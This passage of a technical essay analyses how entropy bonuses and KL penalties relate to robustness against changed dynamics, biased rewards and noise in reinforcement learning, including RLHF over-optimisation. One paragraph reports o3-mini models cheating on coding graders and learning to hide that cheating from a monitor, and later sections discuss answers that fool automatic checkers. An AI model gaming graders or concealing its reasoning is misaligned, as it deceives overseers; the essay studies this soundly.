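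Because of the invalid dynamics, Derman and colleagues' optimality result also requires ε_p to stay below two limits. The first is roughly (1−γ)/(γ√|S|), where |S| is the number of states. For 25 states and γ = 0.9 this is 0.022, enough to move only 1.6 percentage points of probability from one next state to another. They write that the meaning of the second limit is unclear, but it works out to the smallest transition probability in the state. In an ordinary grid, most squares can't be reached in one step, so the second limit is zero and the theorem covers no change in the dynamics. If the set contains only valid probability distributions, the worst-case update is a contraction with factor γ at any radius, and neither limit is necessary.

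Learning with such a penalty is harder than planning with it, because the gradient of the penalty depends on the gradient of V, which depends on the penalty. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by showing that the worst dynamics differ from the nominal ones by a rank-one change. The adversary shifts probability between next states in the same pattern everywhere, and only the size of the shift varies with the state and action. This gives an explicit formula for the robust gradient, which can be estimated with the same time complexity as the ordinary gradient. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the same structure to evaluate policies when the adversary's budget is not rectangular.

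### Two different sets of rewards

The reward half of the penalty can be compared directly with entropy. Derman and colleagues work out which reward changes correspond to an entropy bonus at α = 1. For each action, the change can be any value of at least −log π(a|s), so the set excludes the training reward whenever the agent acts at random, much like Eysenbach and Levine's set with no budget. A KL penalty shifts each interval by log π₀(a|s), so the interval starts at the worst-case change from the duality argument.

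Unlike these intervals, the norm ball does not move when the policy changes. It is centred on the training reward and treats increases and decreases in reward alike. It also leads to different behaviour. With a radius of 0.5, the best policy always takes the first action and guarantees 1.5, whereas the soft policy at α = 1 guarantees 1.34 and choosing by a fair coin flip guarantees 1.15. Randomising improves the guarantee only when the radius exceeds 1, the gap between the two rewards. At a radius of 2, the best policy takes the first action with probability 0.689.

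Even this much randomness is needed only when the two actions share one budget, as in the two-step task for Theorem 4.2. Derman and colleagues show that if each action has its own budget, some deterministic policy is optimal, whether the rewards or the dynamics change.

### Entropy and rare disasters

An agent may also need protection against bad luck in an environment that hasn't changed. A common measure of this risk is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction of episodes, such as the worst tenth. CVaR at one tenth is also the worst-case expected return when an adversary can make any outcome up to ten times as likely.

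Ashlag and colleagues prove that entropy can damage this measure without limit. For any temperature and any fraction, there is a task in which the entropy-regularised optimum has a lower CVaR than the ordinary optimum, by as much as one likes. (The formula in the paper's main text averages the best returns, but the proof uses the worst, as intended.)

In this construction, the agent chooses once between two actions. The first gives a guaranteed return R. The second is a gamble with an expected return slightly below R, a small chance of a terrible outcome and a compensating chance of a very good one. An agent that maximises only expected return always takes the first action. An entropy-regularised agent takes the gamble about half the time, because the two expected returns are almost equal.

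Suppose R = 10, α = 1, and the gamble returns −1,000 with probability 0.1 and 122.2 otherwise, averaging 9.99. The soft policy gambles with probability 0.4975, which lowers its expected return by only 0.005. But nearly half of its worst tenth of episodes end in −1,000, so the CVaR falls from 10 to about −492.

The result reverses if the gamble averages 10.01. The ordinary agent then always takes it and has a CVaR of −1,000, while the soft agent takes it only half the time and has a CVaR of about −497. The theorem therefore proves that entropy does not reliably protect against rare disasters, but not that it usually makes them worse. Neither agent accounts for the spread of returns, so which one does better depends on whether the gamble's average is slightly higher or lower than the alternative's.

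### Soft learning with an explicit adversary

An agent can keep the entropy bonus and add a worst case over dynamics. Mai and Jaillet do this by placing a minimum inside the soft update. When the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, the update is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ min over p̃ of E_p̃[V(s′)]

The formulas for the soft value and the soft policy stay the same. Mai and Jaillet prove that the update is a contraction and that it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary moves first.

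If the actions in a state share a budget, the worst dynamics depend on the policy. In this case, Mai and Jaillet let the adversary move first. The adversary minimises Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α), a convex problem when the robust set is convex, and the agent replies with the soft policy for the resulting dynamics. The method needs the nominal probabilities, the robust set and a solver for the inner minimum. With a single KL limit per state and action, the solver multiplies the computing time by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. Solver errors matter more at low temperatures, because the bound on the policy error they cause grows exponentially in 1/α.

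Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, extend the idea to soft actor-critic with continuous actions, for an agent that learns from a fixed dataset. The adversary may choose any next-state distribution within a KL divergence ε of the nominal one. Searching over all such distributions is impractical, but duality reduces the search to a single number λ:

min over p̃ of E_p̃[V(s′)] = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λ log E_p[ exp(−V(s′)/λ) ] − λε ]

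The logarithm here is closely related to the soft value, but it takes a soft minimum over what may happen next, whereas soft value iteration takes a soft maximum over the agent's actions.

Suppose a risky action leads to states worth 9 and 1 with equal probability, and a safe action always leads to a state worth 4.5. With a KL limit of ε = 0.1, the worst-case value of the risky action is 3.24. The safe action keeps its value because, under a KL limit, the adversary cannot add transitions that the nominal dynamics rule out. At α = 1, with no immediate rewards or discounting, an ordinary soft policy takes the risky action with probability 0.62, and the robust soft policy does so with probability 0.22.

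The best λ differs for every state and action, so Cui and colleagues train a network to predict it. The formula also takes the logarithm of an average over next states, which requires several samples of the next state for the same state and action. A dataset usually contains only one, so they train a generative model of the next state and sample from that. Their convergence proof assumes a finite set of actions, as the original proof for soft actor-critic does.

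The robust agent and plain soft actor-critic both have the entropy bonus, but the robust agent did much better when the dynamics changed. The bonus alone evidently left considerable room for more protection. In a lunar-landing task with a 20% change in engine power, the robust agent had an average reward of 240, while every competitor was below 180. With 30% less power, its reward was 9.8 times that of soft actor-critic. In a pendulum task with a 20% change in length, its advantage was 35%. Its training took up to 2.6 times as long.

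The shape of the robust set still limits which changes the agent is prepared for. If the warehouse robot's nominal model has every move succeeding, being blocked by a pallet has probability zero, so no KL radius includes it. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning* (Lu, Sester and Zhang, 2025) instead uses the Sinkhorn distance, a smoothed measure of how far probability has to move between states. The resulting set can include new outcomes, but only those allowed by a prior that the designer supplies. A distribution's Sinkhorn distance from itself is generally not zero, so a small radius can exclude the nominal environment, a defect the entropy sets share. Lu and colleagues explicitly assume a radius large enough to include it.

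Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, avoid choosing a radius. They train several models of the dynamics on the same data and use whichever gives the lowest value at each update. The models tend to disagree where data are scarce, so the agent is most cautious there, but the method can't detect an error that all the models share. Each update also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Lin and colleagues prove that these updates, when computed exactly, never lower the worst-case return and converge to the best robust policy for the original objective, which has no penalty. The KL penalty makes the optimisation manageable, while the robustness comes from using the lowest value across the models.

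### A bonus for visiting many states

The state-entropy bonus α H(d), where d(s) is again the share of time the agent spends in state s, also protects against changed rewards. Ashlag and colleagues prove an exact guarantee for it, like the one for policy entropy but with a different adversary. Let Δr(s) be the average amount by which the adversary lowers the agent's reward in state s, and S the number of states. The adversary must satisfy

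α log( (1/S) Σ_s exp(Δr(s)/α) ) ≤ ε

and the guaranteed average reward is E[r] + α(H(d) − log S) − ε. The worst case lowers the reward in state s by α log(S d(s)) + ε, so it takes most where the agent spends most time. To do this, the adversary has to know where the agent goes. The adversary behind policy entropy uses only the action probabilities within each state.

The difference is clear if the warehouse has two equally good corridors, each nine squares long. Every trip begins at a junction, where the robot goes left or right, and in each corridor square it holds the parcel with one of two equivalent grips. At α = 1 and ε = 0, the two adversaries can take these amounts per step:

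| Robot's behaviour | Adversary who sees action probabilities | Adversary who sees where the robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| Always left, random grip | 0.069 | 0.642 |
| Random corridor, fixed grip | 0.624 | 0.018 |

The first robot has 90% of the maximum policy entropy but never enters the right-hand corridor, so a penalty for using the left-hand one would affect every trip. A state-entropy bonus favours the second robot, whose visits are spread more evenly across states. Ashlag and colleagues' obstacle experiments test whether this spread also helps when a route is blocked.

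As with the KL penalty, a higher temperature lets the adversary concentrate its changes. In the 19-square warehouse with ε = 0.1, no square could lose more than 0.1 at a temperature near zero, but at very high temperatures a single square could lose 1.9 while the others stayed the same.

In this guarantee, Δr(s) is an average over the agent's own actions, so the set of rewards can differ between policies. The KL penalty's state-by-state limit avoids this weakness, which also disappears if rewards depend only on the state. State entropy is also hard to measure. With the usual nearest-neighbour estimator in D dimensions, the error shrinks as n^(−1/D) in the number of trajectories n, compared with n^(−1/2) for policy entropy. In four dimensions, cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many trajectories, instead of 100 times.

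### What entropy has in its favour

The argument for policy entropy is that it is easy to apply and the designer has to choose only one number. An explicitly robust method needs a nominal model, or enough data to learn one, as well as a type and size for the uncertainty set, and a poor choice can reduce performance. In the example with the safe and risky actions, the robust soft policy has an expected value of 4.61 if nothing changes, compared with 4.81 for the ordinary soft policy. In the worst case, it gets 4.22 instead of 3.72. Ashlag and colleagues also report that policy entropy often helps in their experiments, despite the limits set by the theorem.

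Computing time is a much weaker objection to robust methods now that their updates take two or three times as long as standard ones, instead of thousands of times. It is harder to answer the objection that a designer may have no idea which dynamics to expect. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) offers one option, which is to consider all dynamics and penalize the adversary for departing from the nominal ones. With a KL penalty, this amounts to fixing λ in the formula above instead of ε. The designer still has to pick a number, as with entropy, but this number controls caution about what happens next, while the temperature controls how evenly the agent spreads its actions. A designer who relies on the temperature accepts whatever set of disturbances it implies.

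## Which reward biases the guarantees cover

Designers rarely know exactly how their reward is wrong, but two kinds of theorem can still bound the effect of the error. A perturbation bound uses only the size of the bias, and limits how far the agent's values, behaviour and return can move. The adversarial guarantee covers biases of a particular form, which depends on the temperature and the reference policy. Below, b(s,a) is the training reward minus the true reward, so b is positive when the training reward is too high. The norm ‖b‖ is the largest absolute value of b over all states and actions.

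### How far a bias moves the agent

Let Q be the soft action values for the true reward r, and Q_b those for the training reward r + b. The two rewards differ by at most ‖b‖, and the soft update is a contraction with factor γ. Therefore

‖Q_b − Q‖ ≤ ‖b‖ + γ‖Q_b − Q‖, which gives ‖Q_b − Q‖ ≤ ‖b‖/(1−γ)

The same argument works for the ordinary maximum, so soft values are no more stable than ordinary ones. The bound does not depend on the temperature, and a constant bias attains it in both cases. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026), which studies large populations of interacting agents, has a similar result, in which the temperature matters only in the step from values to policies.

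For that step, suppose the action values in a state change at rates v(a). The soft policy then changes at the rate π(a)(v(a) − v̄)/α, where v̄ is the average of v under π. The absolute values of these rates add up to the average distance of v from its mean, divided by α, which is at most the largest |v(a)| divided by α. Adding up the changes on the way from Q to Q_b gives

Σₐ |π_b(a|s) − π(a|s)| ≤ ‖b‖/(α(1−γ))

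A greedy policy has no such bound. If two actions tie, an arbitrarily small bias can move all the probability from one to the other, for a total change of 2. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves both this result and the soft policy's bound, which it states in total variation distance, half the sum above. It also shows that a policy can jump even if it chooses at random among the tied best actions, because a tiny bias can leave only one of them best. Randomness alone therefore doesn't make a policy stable, and the soft policy is stable because its probabilities vary continuously with the values.

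Xu uses these jumps to explain failures in language models. In one case, OpenAI's o3-mini models trained on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed, and attempts to cheat rose to nearly 80%. In a related experiment, developers added a penalty for reasoning that revealed cheating, and the model learned to hide it. But Xu acknowledges that the size of that reward change is unknown, so the case does not establish that a small change caused the jump, since a large change in reward can also move a smooth policy a long way.

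The smoothness bound is weak for long tasks. The total change in probability cannot exceed 2, so the bound is informative only if ‖b‖ is below 2α(1−γ), which is 0.002 when α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

The size of a bias is also a poor measure of its effect. In an infinite-horizon discounted task, adding the same constant to every reward does not change the policy, so half the difference between the largest and smallest bias can replace ‖b‖ in the policy bound. A bias of the form γE[f(s′)] − f(s), for any function f of the state, also leaves the soft and greedy policies unchanged, because it lowers every action value in state s by the same amount, f(s).

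If the designer knows the direction of the bias, a sharper bound on the values is available. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding*, derive upper and lower limits on the optimal soft values from any estimate of them. Applying their theorem to values learned under a biased reward gives

b(s,a) + γ min b/(1−γ) ≤ Q_b(s,a) − Q(s,a) ≤ b(s,a) + γ max b/(1−γ)

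If every bias lies between 0 and 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the learned value is too high by at least b(s,a) and at most b(s,a) + 1.8. The symmetric bound allows an error of up to 2 in either direction. Adamczyk and colleagues use their limits to clip the agent's estimates during training, which speeds up learning. Clipping cannot reveal a bias, though, because an agent that sees only the training reward computes limits that tighten around the biased value Q_b.

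### What the bias costs in true return

Changing the reward by at most ‖b‖ changes the return of any fixed policy by at most ‖b‖/(1−γ). Let π_best be the best policy for the true reward and π_greedy the best policy for the training reward. Write J for the true return and J_b for the return on the training reward. Then

J(π_greedy) ≥ J_b(π_greedy) − ‖b‖/(1−γ) ≥ J_b(π_best) − ‖b‖/(1−γ) ≥ J(π_best) − 2‖b‖/(1−γ)

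The soft policy may also give up α log|A|/(1−γ) on the training reward, so its loss is at most

( 2‖b‖ + α log|A| )/(1−γ)

By this measure, the soft policy is never safer than the greedy one. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) derives the second term, α log|A|/(1−γ), as an upper bound on the error in the values when the agent uses softmax averages at a fixed temperature. *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes* (2019) shows that soft value iteration at a fixed temperature keeps some error however long it runs, and that lowering the temperature over time removes it. With a biased reward, lowering the temperature removes only the loss from softening and leaves the agent with the greedy policy for the wrong reward. Müller and Cayci show that the loss from softening shrinks exponentially in 1/α.

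An upper bound can be loose, so the fact that the soft bound is larger does not settle which agent does worse. For a single decision among n actions, the exact worst case is available. One action is best, all the others fall short by the same amount, and the bias lowers the best action's reward by ‖b‖ and raises the others' by ‖b‖. The greedy agent can lose 2‖b‖. The soft agent's largest loss L satisfies

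(L/α) exp(L/α) = (n−1) exp(2‖b‖/α − 1)

With ‖b‖ = 0.1 and α = 0.1:

| Number of actions | Greedy agent's worst loss | Soft agent's worst loss | Soft agent's general bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.162 | 0.339 |
| 7 | 0.200 | 0.207 | 0.395 |
| 20 | 0.200 | 0.288 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.417 | 0.661 |

The soft agent is safer when there are few actions, because it never commits fully to the wrong one. In this example, the change comes at seven actions, when it starts to lose more by spreading probability over inferior actions than it gains by hedging.

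### A small bias between two close actions

Suppose two actions have true rewards of 1 and 0.9, but the training reward for the second is 0.2 too high, so the agent trains on rewards of 1 and 1.1. The greedy agent always takes the second action and loses 0.1. With α = 0.1, the soft agent takes it with probability 0.731 and loses 0.073 on average. Without the bias, the greedy agent loses nothing and the soft agent loses 0.027 on average. The bias therefore adds 0.1 to the greedy agent's loss but only 0.046 to the soft agent's.

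| Overpayment for the second action | Greedy agent's loss | Soft agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.027 |
| 0.09 | 0 | 0.048 |
| 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.052 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.098 |

The greedy agent's loss jumps when the excess reward passes 0.1, while the soft agent's loss rises gradually. This gradual rise does not give the soft agent a lower average loss, though. If the excess is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, both agents lose 0.05 on average.

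Random errors in the reward have a smaller effect than a bias of the same size. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) analyses a method that trains a language model by sampling several answers to a question and weighting each by the softmax of its reward, with temperature α. Errors of at most δ can change a weight by a factor of up to exp(2δ/α). If the errors average to zero and are small compared with α, their expected effect is of order σ²/α², where σ is their standard deviation. A bias b has an effect of order ‖b‖/α. When σ and ‖b‖ are both a tenth of the temperature, the effects are roughly 0.01 for the random errors and 0.1 for the bias. In the two-action example, the excess reward is twice the temperature, which is too large for the SoftmaxGRPO bound to be useful.

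### Overpayments that nothing offsets

The adversarial guarantee takes the shape of the bias into account. With a KL penalty and no budget, duality gives a lower bound on the true return if, in every state,

Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(b(s,a)/α) ≤ 1

This condition always holds when the training reward never exceeds the true reward, since a higher true reward can only increase a policy's return. If the training reward is too high for one action, the condition requires it to be too low for another action in the same state. By Jensen's inequality, the average bias (training reward minus true reward) under the reference policy cannot be positive in any state, at any temperature.

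There is also a ceiling. Each term in the sum must be at most 1, so no overpayment can exceed −α log π₀(a|s), which is α log n for a uniform reference over n actions. With four actions and α = 1, the ceiling is 1.386, and the offsets grow quickly as the overpayment approaches it:

| Overpayment for one action | Underpayment needed for each of the other three |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.244 |
| 1 | 0.850 |
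| 1.3 | 2.205 |
| 1.386 (the ceiling) | no finite amount is enough |

Ordinary reward errors seldom come with such offsets. If the warehouse robot's reward counts parcels moved instead of parcels delivered intact, the reward for rough handling is too high, but the reward for careful handling isn't too low by a matching amount. If a faulty sensor adds 0.5 to the reward for one action and leaves the rest unchanged, the resulting reward is outside the set at every temperature.

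A bias of this kind needs a budget. In the version that Ashlag and colleagues give, overpaying one of n actions by c, with a uniform reference, requires

ε = α log( (n − 1 + exp(c/α))/n )

and lowers the guarantee by the same amount. Take four actions, α = 1, a training reward of (2, 0, 0, 0) and a true reward of (−1, 0, 0, 0). The overpayment is 3 and the budget needed is 1.753. The soft policy takes the first action with probability 0.711, and its guarantee is −0.80.

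| Policy | Return on the training reward | Guarantee | Return on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy | 1.42 | −0.80 | −0.71 |
| Always the first action | 2 | −1.14 | −1 |
| All four actions equally often | 0.5 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| The other three actions equally often | 0 | −2.04 | 0 |

Every policy in the table meets its guarantee, and the soft policy's is the highest. But the soft policy takes the harmful action 71% of the time, and two other policies earn more under the true reward. The policy that never takes the harmful action has the lowest guarantee. A budget of 1.753 admits many rewards besides the true one, including some that punish the three harmless actions. The soft policy hedges against all of them, which here means mostly against mistakes the designer did not make.

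Raising the temperature helps here, at a price if the training reward turns out to be right:

| Temperature α | Budget needed | Guarantee | Soft policy's return on the true reward | Soft policy's return if the training reward is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.31 | −0.98 | −0.95 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 1.75 | −0.80 | −0.71 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 1.25 | −0.54 | −0.48 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.93 | −0.35 | −0.33 | 0.66 |

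The probability of the harmful action stays above a quarter at every temperature. With a uniform reference, the soft policy always gives the highest probability to the action with the highest learned value, so it cannot do better than the uniform policy when that action is the wrong one.

In a task with many states, the budget is an average over the states the agent visits. If the over-rewarded action is available in a tenth of those visits, the average budget needed falls to 0.18. But the excess reward also makes the state where the action is available look more valuable, so the agent learns to visit it more often. If the share of visits rises to a half, the average budget needed rises to 0.88.

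### When the reference policy already avoids the mistake

A KL penalty towards a well-chosen policy can reduce the harm from a biased reward much more than an entropy bonus can. Suppose that, in the four-action case, the reference policy takes the harmful action 1% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other actions. At α = 1, the agent then takes the harmful action with probability 0.069 instead of 0.711, and its true return is −0.07. The budget needed falls to 0.17, and the guarantee improves to −0.11. The ceiling on how much the reward can overvalue the harmful action rises from 1.386 to 4.605, because it is higher when the reference policy takes that action less often.

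The improvement comes from information in the reference policy that the reward lacks. If the first action had really been worth 2, the same penalty would have limited the agent's return to 0.14.

Developers commonly use the penalty this way with language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions. A KL penalty keeps it close to the base model, which is the language model before this training. Brekelmans and colleagues mention learning from human preferences as a setting where their adversarial interpretation is especially relevant, since the reward is only an estimate.

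The interpretation gives a useful result if the errors are well behaved. Treat a whole answer as one action, and call the learned reward the proxy and the true reward the utility. If the proxy's error is normally distributed over the base model's answers, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the budget needed is

α log E[exp(error/α)] = σ²/(2α)

where the expectation is over the base model's answers. The optimal policy's penalised proxy reward is at least the base model's average proxy reward, which equals its average utility. After subtracting the budget, the trained model's average utility can therefore be at most σ²/(2α) below the base model's. For σ = 1, that is 0.5 at α = 1 and 5 at α = 0.1. This holds even if the errors depend on the utility. It limits how much harm training can do, and does not promise any improvement.

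### Heavy-tailed errors

That budget is finite only if large errors are rare enough. A distribution has a heavy right tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. If the errors have such a tail, E[exp(error/α)] is infinite at every temperature α, so no finite budget is large enough.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in the first theorem of *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

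The construction raises the probability of exceeding a very high threshold t to c/t. This raises the average by at least about c for any such t, while the KL divergence falls towards zero as t grows. For example, suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x ≥ 1. Raising the probability of an error above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand increases the average error by 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.02. If the errors had an exponential tail with mean 1 instead, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 12.2.

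To apply this to language models, Kwa and colleagues assume that each step appends a token (a word or part of a word) to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. They conclude that if the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed while the utility is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a KL divergence near zero, and no more utility than the base model. No penalty weight can prevent this, because there is almost no divergence to penalise. For the soft policy, the weights π₀ exp(proxy/α) sum to infinity, so no optimal policy exists.

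The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy reward and the divergence both grow, in which case utility might grow too. They worry more about training that holds the divergence to a fixed target, because the agent can then raise its proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme and letting its other answers get worse.

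Their positive result needs much stronger assumptions. If the error and the utility are independent, both have light tails and the utility has no upper limit, then utility grows without bound as the penalty weight goes to zero. The reason is visible in the soft policy. The weight exp(proxy/α) splits into one factor for the utility and one for the error, so the error has no effect on how the policy selects for utility. Suppose both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At α = 0.25, the trained model has an average utility of 4, exactly as it would without any error. The error only doubles the KL divergence, from 8 to 16. (The paper's definition of a light tail includes exponential tails, for which the optimal policy stops existing once α is small enough. The argument needs thinner tails than that, such as those of a normal distribution.)

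An error that averages zero at every level of utility can still limit what training achieves if it is not independent of utility. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, utility is standard normal, and the error has a variance of 4 when utility is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The answers with the highest proxy reward are then mediocre ones with large positive errors, so selecting harder for the proxy raises average utility only to a limit of 1. The paper gives this limit as 0, but among the mediocre answers, those with utility near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high proxy reward, so they come to dominate.

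To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, built on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 ordinary samples from a chat model with the larger one. Most of the reward distributions looked approximately normal, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35, whereas the exploit in the theorem gains a large reward with a small divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

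Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising against a learned reward for too long lowers the true reward. Independent, light-tailed errors would not cause this decline. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and utility, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF. Dependence seems the natural explanation to me, since a reward model's mistakes come from features of the answers that also affect quality.

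One remedy is to bound the reward, which rules out heavy tails but can introduce its own bias. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to care about very large gains or losses if its reward were clipped.

### KL penalties and over-optimisation since 2025

Research from the past year has shifted from tails to a simpler limitation. Under a KL penalty with weight α, two outputs that are equally likely under the reference policy end up with probabilities in the ratio exp(difference in proxy reward/α). If the proxy ranks such a pair the wrong way round, the trained model does too, as *GARDO* (2025) points out for image generators. Changing α makes the wrong preference weaker or stronger but never reverses it, as in the four-action case. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) likewise states that the penalty "bounds how much the policy changes, not the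 direction of that change".

The same formula applies when good and bad outputs earn identical rewards, which is common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose a base model gives correct answers 6% of the time, answers that fool the checker 4% of the time, and rejected answers otherwise. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and α = 0.3, the optimal policy gives correct answers 45% of the time and answers that fool the checker 30% of the time. The ratio stays at three to two at every temperature because the penalty preserves the base model's mix of accepted answers.

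Whether that helps depends on what training would have done without the penalty. In the setting studied by *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training one shared policy on many prompts can either suppress or amplify answers that exploit the checker. In a case where it suppressed them, raising the penalty weight to 0.3 removed the benefit and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, averaged over ten runs. The paper concludes that "KL is not a free defense", since the penalty helps only if the base model's mix of answers is better than the one training would reach. In other cases, sharing the policy amplified the exploits, so a pull towards the base model could be an improvement.

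*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) starts from the usual justification for the penalty, which is that it keeps the agent near the initial policy, where the reward model is most accurate because it was trained on samples from that policy. But staying close also limits how much the agent can learn. The paper instead penalises the size of the policy gradient, which steers training towards flat optima, where small changes in the policy hardly affect the reward. It argues that the proxy reward is more accurate there. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that the theory connecting flat optima with accurate proxies needs several assumptions, including continuous actions, a Gaussian policy with fixed covariance and a true reward that changes gradually. Text is discrete, so it does not obviously meet these assumptions.

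*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", because the agent still maximises a wrong reward, only over a smaller set of policies. The paper instead adds a robust correction to the proxy reward itself before the agent optimises it. It also cites two projects from 2025 that successfully trained reasoning models without a KL penalty. At least one used rule-based rewards, so its success is weak evidence about rewards learned from human judgements, where the errors are likely to be larger and less regular.

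*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses a worst-case analysis to decide which outputs people should label to improve a reward model. The adversary chooses from an explicit class of rewards, which the designer can inspect and change. With an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, the temperature and the reference policy determine this class implicitly. It is the wrong class when the reward is too high for a single action, unless the reference policy already avoids that action.

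## Noise in actions and observations

Action noise occurs when the environment carries out a slightly different action from the one the agent chose, as when a warehouse robot's wheels slip. Observation noise occurs when the agent sees a distorted version of the state, as when the robot's camera is jittery.

The difference matters mathematically, as Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) explain in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*. Action noise amounts to a change in the dynamics. If ρ(ã|a) is the probability that the environment carries out ã when the agent chooses a, the agent in effect faces

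p′(s′|s,a) = Σ_ã ρ(ã|a) p(s′|s,ã)

With action noise, the task is still an ordinary decision problem. Observation noise hides the true state, which turns the task into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The best agent then generally has to combine past observations to estimate that state.

### How soft value counts options

Entropy may help against action noise because soft value is higher where more actions are safe. Suppose every reward is zero, the dynamics are deterministic, failure is forbidden and the task lasts a fixed number of steps without discounting. Let N_t(s) be the number of action sequences of length t that start in s and avoid failure. With no steps left, the value is 0 = α log 1. If the value with t−1 steps left is α log N_{t−1}, then each term exp(V/α) in the log-sum-exp equals N_{t−1}(s′), and adding these up over the safe actions gives N_t(s). Therefore

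V_t(s) = α log N_t(s)

An agent that can stay where it has four safe actions earns α log 4 per step, which is α log 2 more than it would earn where it has two. With discounting, the value is no longer an exact count, but the agent still prefers to be where it has more safe actions.

A small example has three positions in a row leading away from a cliff. At each step, the agent can move towards the cliff, stay or move away, except that moving towards the cliff is forbidden in the position next to it. In the farthest position, the agent can still choose to move away, but it hits a wall and stays where it is.

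| Steps left | Surviving sequences next to the cliff | In the middle | By the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 |
| 10 | 16,213 | 29,196 | 36,388 |

The soft policy makes all surviving sequences equally likely. With ten steps left, an agent in the middle moves away from the cliff with probability 0.445 and towards it with probability 0.198, although both moves are safe for now. Over a long task, the agent spends 11% of its time next to the cliff, compared with 25% for an agent that chooses uniformly at random among the safe actions without looking ahead.

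Now suppose the position next to the cliff gives a reward of 1 per step. The agent has two safe actions there instead of three, so each step there reduces its entropy bonus by α log(3/2) = 0.405α. Below a temperature of 2.47, the reward is larger than this reduction, and the soft policy's most likely action is to go to the edge and stay there. Above 2.47, its most likely action is to retreat to the wall. The threshold is the same at any discount factor.

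After training, each agent always chooses its most likely action, but on 10% of steps the environment replaces that choice with one of the three actions at random. When each agent starts from its preferred position, the low-temperature agent survives 100 steps about 4% of the time and the high-temperature agent 99.6% of the time. However, the high-temperature agent gives up nearly all of the reward.

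Action noise changes the dynamics, so the KL bound from the proof of Theorem 4.2 applies to it. In this example, the bound guarantees a survival probability of 0.1% for the agent at the edge and 3.4% for the agent by the wall. These are the probabilities that noise never moves the agent off course. The bound does not account for recovery from slips, which provides the real protection.

Counting options is also an imperfect measure of safety. Suppose the robot can beep as it moves, but only next to the cliff. Each move there comes in two versions, with and without a beep, so the edge has four safe actions and the other positions have three. Entropy then attracts the robot to the edge, although a random action there is as likely as before to send it over.

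### Replacing a forbidden failure with a penalty

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) study this mechanism in *Viability of Future Actions*, assuming finitely many states and actions and deterministic dynamics. They call a state viable if some policy can avoid failure from there forever. A robot moving too fast to stop before a wall is already in a non-viable state. In their constrained problem, the agent maximises its return plus α times its discounted entropy, and may only take actions that keep it in viable states. Its policy's entropy in a state is therefore at most the logarithm of the number of viable actions there.

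They use a policy's total discounted entropy as a measure of robustness and prove that it never falls as the temperature rises. Let G be the return and S the entropy, and let policy 1 be optimal at α₁ and policy 2 at a higher temperature α₂. Each is at least as good as the other at its own temperature:

G₁ + α₁S₁ ≥ G₂ + α₁S₂ and G₂ + α₂S₂ ≥ G₁ + α₂S₁

Adding these gives (α₂ − α₁)(S₂ − S₁) ≥ 0, so S₂ is at least S₁. Massiani and colleagues also prove that the policy approaches the one with the most entropy as α grows. But neither proof involves noise, and both also apply to the beeping robot. The claim that these policies tolerate action noise is based on experiments, and Massiani and colleagues leave a formal version to future work.

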